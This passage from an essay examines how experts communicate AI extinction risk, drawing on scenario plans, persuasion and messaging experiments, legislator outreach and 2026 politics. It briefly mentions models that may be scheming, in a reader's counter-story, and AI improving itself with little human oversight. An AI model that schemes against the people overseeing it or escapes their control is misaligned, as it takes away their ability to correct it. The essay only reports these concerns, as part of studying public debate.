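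An expert can find many problems like these without a 90-page scenario, by writing a paragraph about what people will do once a rule is in force. Scenarios are more useful for plans with many parts, where a fix for one problem can cause another several years later.

### Recommending something that can be picked apart

The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, partly to protect its credibility, though there is little evidence that advocacy makes people trust scientists much less. The AI 2040 team thinks it should make them. Kokotajlo told Axios (as quoted by Mowshowitz) that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even if the audience probably won't listen. Alexander hopes people will treat the plan as a minimum standard and ask any politician with a different idea whether it would lead to a better outcome.

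The best evidence for this approach is a reader's response to the plan, a short counter-story posted under the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong about how regulators might fail to slow algorithmic progress. In the story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model smoother to use and, as it turns out, smarter. Fifty of the American regulator's 200 staff joined because they care about a data centre that is harming fish. By the time the regulator complains, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, a test suggests that models trained this way may be scheming, but the regulator takes another month to call the president, who is busy with a war and an environmental conference.

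The reader concluded that governments would do better to control chips, and perhaps to dismantle the factories that make them. One of the authors replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure", and explained why a secret project might be more dangerous in such a world. A one-sentence call for international cooperation probably would not have produced such a specific exchange. The team has also changed its mind about the order of events, writing in August that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international deal later.

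The argument against writing a full plan is that it takes its authors far outside their expertise. Forecasting AI progress gives nobody special insight into Canadian voters or the Chinese Communist Party, and a reader impressed by the technical detail may trust the political predictions more than they deserve. The story's vividness makes this worse, for the reasons psychologists have found. Most people will also never see the supplements where the authors admit their doubts. Mowshowitz expects them to reduce the plan to a few sentences, beginning with "We should slow down AI development", and that summary would be no more testable than any other slogan.

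I still prefer the plan to the slogan, because people can see parts of it fail before anyone has to sign a treaty. Alexander says the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core verification work either hasn't started or isn't on track. If the devices aren't ready by 2029, Plan A will be in serious trouble in its first year, regardless of what China wants.

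## Which messages move the public

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. The title is also their slogan, and "it" means superintelligence. The title gives no date or probability, so events can't prove it wrong until somebody builds superintelligence. According to Penguin's page for the book, they compare superintelligence to "a global suicide bomb" and want everyone to immediately stop trying to build it.

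MIRI sees this bluntness as its main strength. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI, while giving out AI safety grants, why he should fund it instead of groups with more Harvard graduates or more famous supporters. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander adds that most people in the field, including him, are uncertain and confused.

The blunt title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the advantage of making clear what they want. The 2023 extinction statement left open what its signatories wanted, which is partly why it attracted signatures. But the book's title also commits Yudkowsky and Soares to near-certainty, while the median AI researcher in surveys puts the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at about 5%. Readers who learn this may decide that the book exaggerates, even though a 5% chance is itself alarming.

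Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a concise book of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. It reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to a LessWrong post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The New Yorker and the Guardian named it among the best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. A bestseller ranking depends on what else is selling at the time, so it doesn't show how many copies were sold, and one commenter wondered how a book with so few Amazon reviews had made the list. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* quotes Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, which was critical but acknowledged that the book was relatively up to date and accessible.

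The title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put off fewer experts than the book's supporters had feared. The post *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists praise from scientists and academics. Its author had assumed that many people believed in the danger but that far fewer would say so publicly, especially by endorsing a book with that title. The endorsements led the author to conclude that this "might be much less true." But endorsements and sales can't show whether the book changed anyone's mind.

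### An evening at Harvard

The best evidence on that comes from a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares summarized the book's argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

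Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 people. With each range counted as its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

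| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The newcomers' average rise of 12 points depends on only nine people. The ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so if nine out of fifteen people each move up one range, the average rises by exactly 12. None of the ten experts moved up. Two moved down, which could easily be chance. The experts had probably heard most of the arguments before, so they were likely to move less whether or not the arguments were good.

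People who attend a lecture on a book with this title are not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. About 180 people attended, so half of them are missing from the results, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. The study's two authors were also the two people on stage, and they acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report a higher number.

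The study has no control group, and without a later survey it can't show how long the changes lasted. It does suggest that an hour of argument can change the views of people who are new to the subject, at least immediately afterwards. Even so, 61% of the audience chose the same range before and after, close to the 65% who kept the same answer in the AI Impacts poll after reading only a short argument.

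Researchers report much larger effects when they ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and then said how it had affected them. After about three minutes of reading, 79% reported being more concerned. But people asked this question can guess which answer the researcher wants, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison.

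One of the four texts in Wilson's study was a story about a gradual loss of control. On average, it raised concern more than an explanation of why AI systems take their goals too literally. But with only about 25 people per text, the differences between the four could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

### The best message and the worst

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI risk, compared far more messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

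The researchers used best-worst scaling. Each question showed a person four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message three or four times on average. In a simplified example where ten people each see the same four messages once, a message's score is the number of people who picked it as most compelling minus the number who picked it as least compelling, divided by ten.

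| Invented message | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Chatbots can harm children | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
| AI will make the rich richer | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| AI could end humanity | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |

The method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could give every message four out of five. But the scores always add up to zero, so they only show how compelling each message was relative to the others. The extinction message could have scored −0.6 even if it had terrified all ten people, or if all four messages had bored them.

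In the real test, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk did worst overall and was last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A single message could greatly change a theme's result. One of the three messages on mental health, in which a user says that AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the theme's average score, which would otherwise have been zero.

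This is decent evidence about which messages Americans prefer when they see several side by side, and a campaigner could reasonably use it to choose one. But the test had no control group, so it can't show whether any message made people more worried than they already were. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but they didn't give participants a petition to sign. Their focus groups also suggest that the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to political action. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

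### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails to mobilize people. People avoid thinking about death and may reject a message that reminds them of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. They also pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

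All three ideas come from earlier research, mostly on other subjects. The message test can't confirm any of them, because it recorded which messages people picked and not why. Some of its results also fit the ideas badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, which is not what we would expect if reminders of death put people off. The theme of children also did well, even though people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots.

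The self-reference effect is more plausible, but people over 65, many of whom are presumably retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, as the researchers suggest, or of the country as a whole. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report similarly mixed evidence from a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents choosing between hypothetical regulations preferred ones that put safety ahead of innovation, and this preference was strongest among people who expected AI to affect them personally. Yet support for regulating AI did not vary significantly by occupation. People who already favour safety may also be more likely to believe that AI will affect them, so the survey can't establish which view came first.

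Trippenbach and colleagues also have evidence from online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People search when they want to know something, so searches are better evidence of interest than survey answers. But this is only one episode, and someone who searches for rules on chatbots may have no view about superintelligence.

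That matters because the researchers hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to laws that also reduce existential risk. They may be right, since a regulator created to deal with chatbots could later use its staff and legal powers for other purposes. But voters who want protection for teenagers may be satisfied once they get it. An expert who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs also comes close to being what Roger Pielke calls a stealth advocate, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, who talk openly about extinction.

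### The year makes little difference

AI 2027 has a year in its title, and a danger that is due soon should worry people more than a distant one. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates have this effect in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

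Taken together, the forecasts made people slightly more worried about unemployment but hardly changed their support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income. The university's article is unclear about how the forecast date mattered, first saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than an imminent upheaval.

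If that is right, scenario writers face a trade-off, because a near date gets headlines but may make the story harder to believe. But the experiment didn't measure how credible people found each forecast, so this is a guess. Finding a significant effect for only one date also doesn't prove that the dates had different effects. The experiment was about jobs, and its participants read a short text, whereas someone who finishes AI 2027 has seen month by month how the scenario reaches its date.

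The results may also be out of date. In early 2024, hardly anyone had used an AI agent that could do a day's work. By September 2026, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). People who ignored a forecast may since have been persuaded by using the technology or by news of layoffs, though a poll can't separate these causes.

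### A petition to sign

The largest of these experiments gave people an opportunity to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, while a control group read none. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced version combined the two. None of the statements concerned extinction.

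Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how the other groups differed from the control group.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
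| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement clearly changed what people thought the government should do and made them much more likely to mention job losses as a reason, but it didn't make them more willing to sign anything. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced mobilization, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization doesn't apply to the pessimistic one. A campaigner who warns about jobs can expect to win some agreement without gaining or losing many signatures.

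At the end of the survey, participants received a link to the petition they had chosen. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. This gap is a good reason to be wary of any study that asks people what would make them act, as the Seismic test did. The gap may be larger than it would be in a real campaign, because the polling company did not let the researchers show the link while people were choosing.

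The researchers could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how few people signed but not which statement led more people to sign. They had also added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people would not worry about standing out, and this may have encouraged a few to sign.

The effect on opinions didn't last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, so people were thinking about other things. Any real campaign would also have to compete with other events for people's attention.

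In the experiment, the statements had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. This is evidence against the idea that warnings about jobs work by making people fear for themselves. People who wanted the government to act seem to have been thinking mainly about the economy as a whole.

### Worried about AI, voting on prices

In September 2026, far more people heard a blunt warning about extinction than had read the book. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, fears about AI "burst into the open", Rothschild (2026) wrote in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. British people were also becoming more worried, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published the week of the warnings.

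YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals concerned about this possibility had risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A study that reports only an average would miss a difference like this. Both sides had heard about the same dangers, so the warnings alone can't explain why only one became more worried. Conservatives may have taken their lead from President Trump, who attacked "doomers" online that September.

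These figures also make one argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* out of date. In November 2025 the paper reported no strong evidence that public concern about existential risk was growing, but that concern has grown a great deal since 2023, at least among liberals.

Most Americans already agree with the general case for regulation. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new rules and thought the government was taking the risks too lightly. There are therefore few people left to persuade that AI should be regulated. But Americans want companies to slow AI development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), so they don't go as far as Yudkowsky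 and Soares.

Americans put other issues ahead of AI when they think about how to vote. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, AI was at 35%, well behind the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%), EconoTimes reports. The economy also ranked high in a Pew Research Center survey, where 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Gallup found that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

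A message can easily make someone more worried about AI without changing this order. Suppose a voter rates their concern from 0 to 10, giving 9 to prices, 8 to health care, 7 to the war and 5 to AI. A lecture that raises the AI rating to 6.5 has had a large effect, and a survey before and after would detect it. But AI still ranks fourth, and the voter will choose the same candidate as before. If the effect fades within two months, as it did in the petition experiment, a lecture in August will make no difference to a November vote.

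Even a voter who puts AI first may not know how to vote on it. In a New York Times/Siena poll from September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a gap within the margin of error. Rothschild adds that both parties keep changing their positions, which makes it hard for voters to tell what either would do. How much priority people give an issue probably depends partly on whether their vote could affect it, which a message about the danger itself can't change.

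Voters do have a clear choice when a company wants to build a data centre nearby. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University, quoted in EconoTimes, said AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters said data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 47% said the same of the situation in Iran. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported local data centres, while 8% liked them for it.

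This supports the Seismic Foundation's view that people respond to what is concrete and close to home. It also shows the limits of that approach for anyone worried about extinction. A town that turns away a data centre may protect its electricity supply and views, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model there.

### A test that nobody has run

The experimental results are fairly consistent. Kestin and Soares, at Harvard, and Hoes and Gilardi, in online experiments, found that arguments and headlines about extinction can raise people's estimates of the danger. Warnings about jobs can increase support for government action. In the studies that also measured policy demands over time, or willingness to act, the effects were small, temporary or absent. Messages about jobs do better than messages about extinction when people compare them, but the two experiments that tested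 warnings about jobs give little reason to think these would mobilize anyone.

None of these studies compared the two themes by what people did afterwards. A researcher could show random groups a message about extinction, jobs, children or an unrelated subject, then a month later ask everyone to rank AI against other issues and count how many had signed a real petition. The study would need to be large. If 3% of people sign without any message and a good message raises this to 4%, each group would need about 5,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would need more than 21,000 people, nearly twice as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed. If the Seismic Foundation had offered its 1,063 participants a petition and 3% had signed, it would have had about 32 signatures to divide among six themes.

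## What reaches legislators

Experts who can't persuade voters to rank AI above the cost of living can try to persuade legislators, a much smaller audience. They have little time, need to keep their party happy, and are used to people wanting something from them, so a message that works on the public may not work on legislators.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment in late 2021 in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislative offices. Every email invited the office to a webinar on AI policy. Some also contained a story, others contained expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails added only the think tank's background and a link to its website. Each of the three types came in two versions, one about technological competition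 and one about ethics, and the researchers randomly assigned each office one of the six emails.

The researchers then counted who clicked on a link, clicked to register for the webinar and attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control email and expert information raised it by 28%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had responded, a 34% rise would bring the figure to about 13%. The two framings also did equally well, regardless of party.

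This is good evidence that stories can get legislators' attention even on a technical subject. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and an aide may have been the one who clicked. The control email offered only an organization's website, which is less appealing than a story or a fact sheet. The study predates ChatGPT by a year, so an email about AI was more novel than it would be now. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, which suggests that novelty may have helped.

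The stories were also quite unlike AI 2027. Schiff and Schiff's summary of the experiment gives as examples the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, and growing competition between the United States and China. Legislators could check both, because the arrest had already happened and the competition was under way. A legislator reading a scenario forecast has to decide whether to believe it, and the experiment can't show how many would.

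### A story that backfired

A less encouraging result comes from childcare policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, invited 7,387 state legislators to an online survey in autumn 2019 and analysed 623 responses. One randomly assigned group read a story about a Denver couple who could not find affordable care for their two children. A second group read a plain argument for the same policies, a third read the argument with a shortened story, and a control group read nothing. The table compares the responses of the full-story and control groups on scales from 1 to 7.

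| What legislators rated | Effect of the story | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intention to promote them | −0.36 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with arguments for them | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Agreement with arguments against them | +0.42 | 0.02 |

The story did not significantly change support for the policies, but it made legislators less inclined to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a briefing. The same story had increased support among the general public that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had already debated childcare, had records to defend, and were suspicious of stories because legislators use stories for their own purposes.

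The evidence for a backfire is fairly weak. A P-value of 0.04 is easy to get by chance when researchers compare several groups on several outcomes, and the results cover only about 8% of the legislators invited. The parties were also already divided on childcare, with Republicans' support almost three points below Democrats' before the legislators read anything. Still, the study's outcome measure is closer than clicks are to what campaigners want. The two experiments are compatible, because a legislator can be curious enough to open a story and then find it unconvincing.

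### How an issue acquires a party

If stories do worst where legislators have already taken sides, it matters whether AI is becoming a partisan issue. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad bipartisan support for regulating AI in those years, even for some rules that might have been controversial.

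Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. For example, the sponsor of a rule on facial recognition could present it as police reform, where both parties have fixed positions, or as a check that a product works before the state buys it. They call choosing a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping". It became harder as lobbyists organized, AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party, and legislators moved from mild measures to tougher ones.

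Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only laws that passed, so they leave out bills that failed because of partisan conflict. The most important finding for experts is that academics helped keep early AI laws bipartisan because both sides found them credible. This is a better argument for neutrality than the fear that the public will trust a scientist less for making any recommendation. An expert who becomes associated with one party may lose the other party's votes, however much the public trusts scientists.

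Experts might also reach legislators through the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Changes in public discussion of AI in general tended to come before similar changes in Congress. But when Schiff separated the messages by theme, the public led only on economics, and public discussion of ethics did not shift what politicians wrote about.

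This fits the finding that jobs are the most compelling theme for ordinary Americans. However, Schiff's method depends on the order of events. If a factory announces layoffs, the public may post about them on Monday and a senator on Thursday, although both are reacting to the announcement.

### What ControlAI told British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, briefed legislators directly. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the rest. About 42% of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures, like most figures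 about the campaign, come from ControlAI or its allies.

The group began without contacts in Parliament and got most meetings by writing to strangers and repeatedly following up. In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80% to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

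García Martínez found that a campaigner who opens by saying that AI could cause extinction has to prove it at once, and lacks the authority to. The briefings therefore opened with the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories, which the parliamentarian could read through. The campaigners then explained that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and don't fully understand the result. They compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to prove them safe before the public uses them.

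In the AI Impacts poll, an appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive of eleven arguments. It may work better in a 45-minute meeting, where the listener recognizes some of the names and can ask questions. Some parliamentarians still asked whether technology executives were exaggerating to attract investors. The campaigners answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had risked large sums to do the same. Other parliamentarians assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, or that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone.

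At the end of their briefings, the campaigners asked parliamentarians to sign a statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation. By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians briefed had signed, although staff and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

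*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that the total reached 125 a year later. Its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They estimate that about 48.5% of the people who met the campaigners and had not already backed the cause went on to back it. Of the 125, 93 sat in Westminster, where they made up roughly 6% of the two houses.

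That is impressive for about three full-time staff, but the success rate doesn't show how many minds the briefings changed. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Nobody recorded their opinions beforehand, and there was no control group. The statement is also easier to sign than one might expect from the word "extinction", because signers are acknowledging what experts have said and asking the government to keep a promise.

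García Martínez adds that recruitment sped up after the first 40 or 50 signatures, when supporters began to introduce colleagues. This fits research described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, which found that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, their usual allies start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Some of ControlAI's later supporters may likewise have been following a colleague they trusted. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist interviewed on the same page, runs experiments in which he gives randomly chosen legislators information about real bills and checks whether their positions change. ControlAI could run a similar test by inviting a random half of the members it has not yet met.

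### From signatures to a bill

The campaign's influence is easier to see in Parliament than AI 2027's is in Washington. In a Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech and quoted the extinction statement, according to the record in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which adds that such bills very rarely become law.

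More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer people signed the letter than the earlier statement, which suggests that some people who want regulation don't want a ban, though some may not have seen the letter. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI in November, the first on the subject according to Davies (2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

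ControlAI has therefore influenced what some legislators say and propose, but it has not yet changed the law. Ministers have far more power over government policy than backbench MPs, but ControlAI had met very few of them. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers so heard arguments from the industry and its supporters most often, though this doesn't show improper influence, since ministers have good reasons to meet companies.

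Andrea reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI's briefings in Canada led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included the AI researcher David Krueger.

### An adviser inside the Senate

Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked for NASA for nearly two decades, had much better access. Wagstaff interviewed for a congressional fellowship on 15 August 2023 and flew to Washington two weeks later to advise Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes giving Kelly a list of ideas for AI legislation and developing the ones he preferred.

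One became a bill for a national strategy and publicity campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. Wagstaff illustrates the need with lawyers whose court filings cited cases that AI had invented. This frames AI as a consumer problem with an immediate harm and a familiar remedy, since the government already ran campaigns on financial literacy.

Getting a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly was difficult. Some offices were busy with a different AI topic, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed, and the two introduced it in July 2024. It did not pass. In May 2025, they and two other senators introduced a version merged with a similar bill. The merged bill left out the national strategy and provided no money for the campaign.

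An expert worked inside a senator's office on a modest proposal with support from both parties. The proposal still had not become law after almost two years. This is one adviser's recollection, but it shows that even good access guarantees little. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, describes the wider situation as "almost no federal AI regulation".

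Wagstaff nonetheless found Congress "hungry for technical expertise" and advises experts to write a one-page brief and, if possible, deliver it in person. García Martínez reached a similar conclusion in London, where an MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems. Few such offices will read the International AI Safety Report or all of AI 2040, so someone has to summarize long documents on one page and discuss them in person. After a legislator interrupted a briefing to ask, "what can I do about it?", García Martínez also learned to say early in a briefing what a legislator could do.

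### A letter to the prime minister

On 30 November 2026, Burnham warned a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He then read from a letter that the government's AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP who had questioned him (Byrne, 2026). The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. It also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

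The passage he read has no characters and gives no date for a catastrophe, so it is much closer in style to the International AI Safety Report than to AI 2027. Burnham framed the issue as one of human control, announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement through the G20, but he did not adopt the ban.

The transcript shows that Burnham used the letter, but not that it changed his mind. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A government department had also just suffered a cyberattack that he believed AI tools had made possible. Byrne says his committee had set out many of the same principles in a report two weeks before. Burnham may already have decided to act and welcomed the letter as justification.

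### Washington in autumn 2026

President Trump's statements moved in a similar direction, but less far. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, framing AI as a matter of national security. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

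The change was more in tone than in policy. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. In setting a condition about China, he treated AI as a race, as Vice President Vance had done when asked about a pause.

Members of Congress mostly treated AI as a dangerous product. By early December they had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill.

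| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would treat an advanced model rather like a new medicine, a comparison ControlAI also uses. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

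In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and repeated both demands, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Of these positions, his is the closest to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Casar had meanwhile prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the danger Burnham's letter described.

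Timing alone doesn't show that experts persuaded Trump to accept guardrails, though several had spoken in the preceding weeks. Jacob Coxon's warning spread on 8 September, the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. But Coxon's warning came six days before Trump said "hoax" and about two months before he accepted guardrails, so someone relying on timing could credit it with both. Trump had also seen the break-in itself, polls showing growing concern and a midterm election campaign, and any of these could have mattered more than something an expert wrote.

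Dates are more useful for ruling causes out than for proving them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) already covered American and British bills on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so his post can't have prompted them. To show that an expert text caused a change, a historian would need the kind of evidence that exists for WarGames, such as dated memos and staff willing to say what the president or senator had read.
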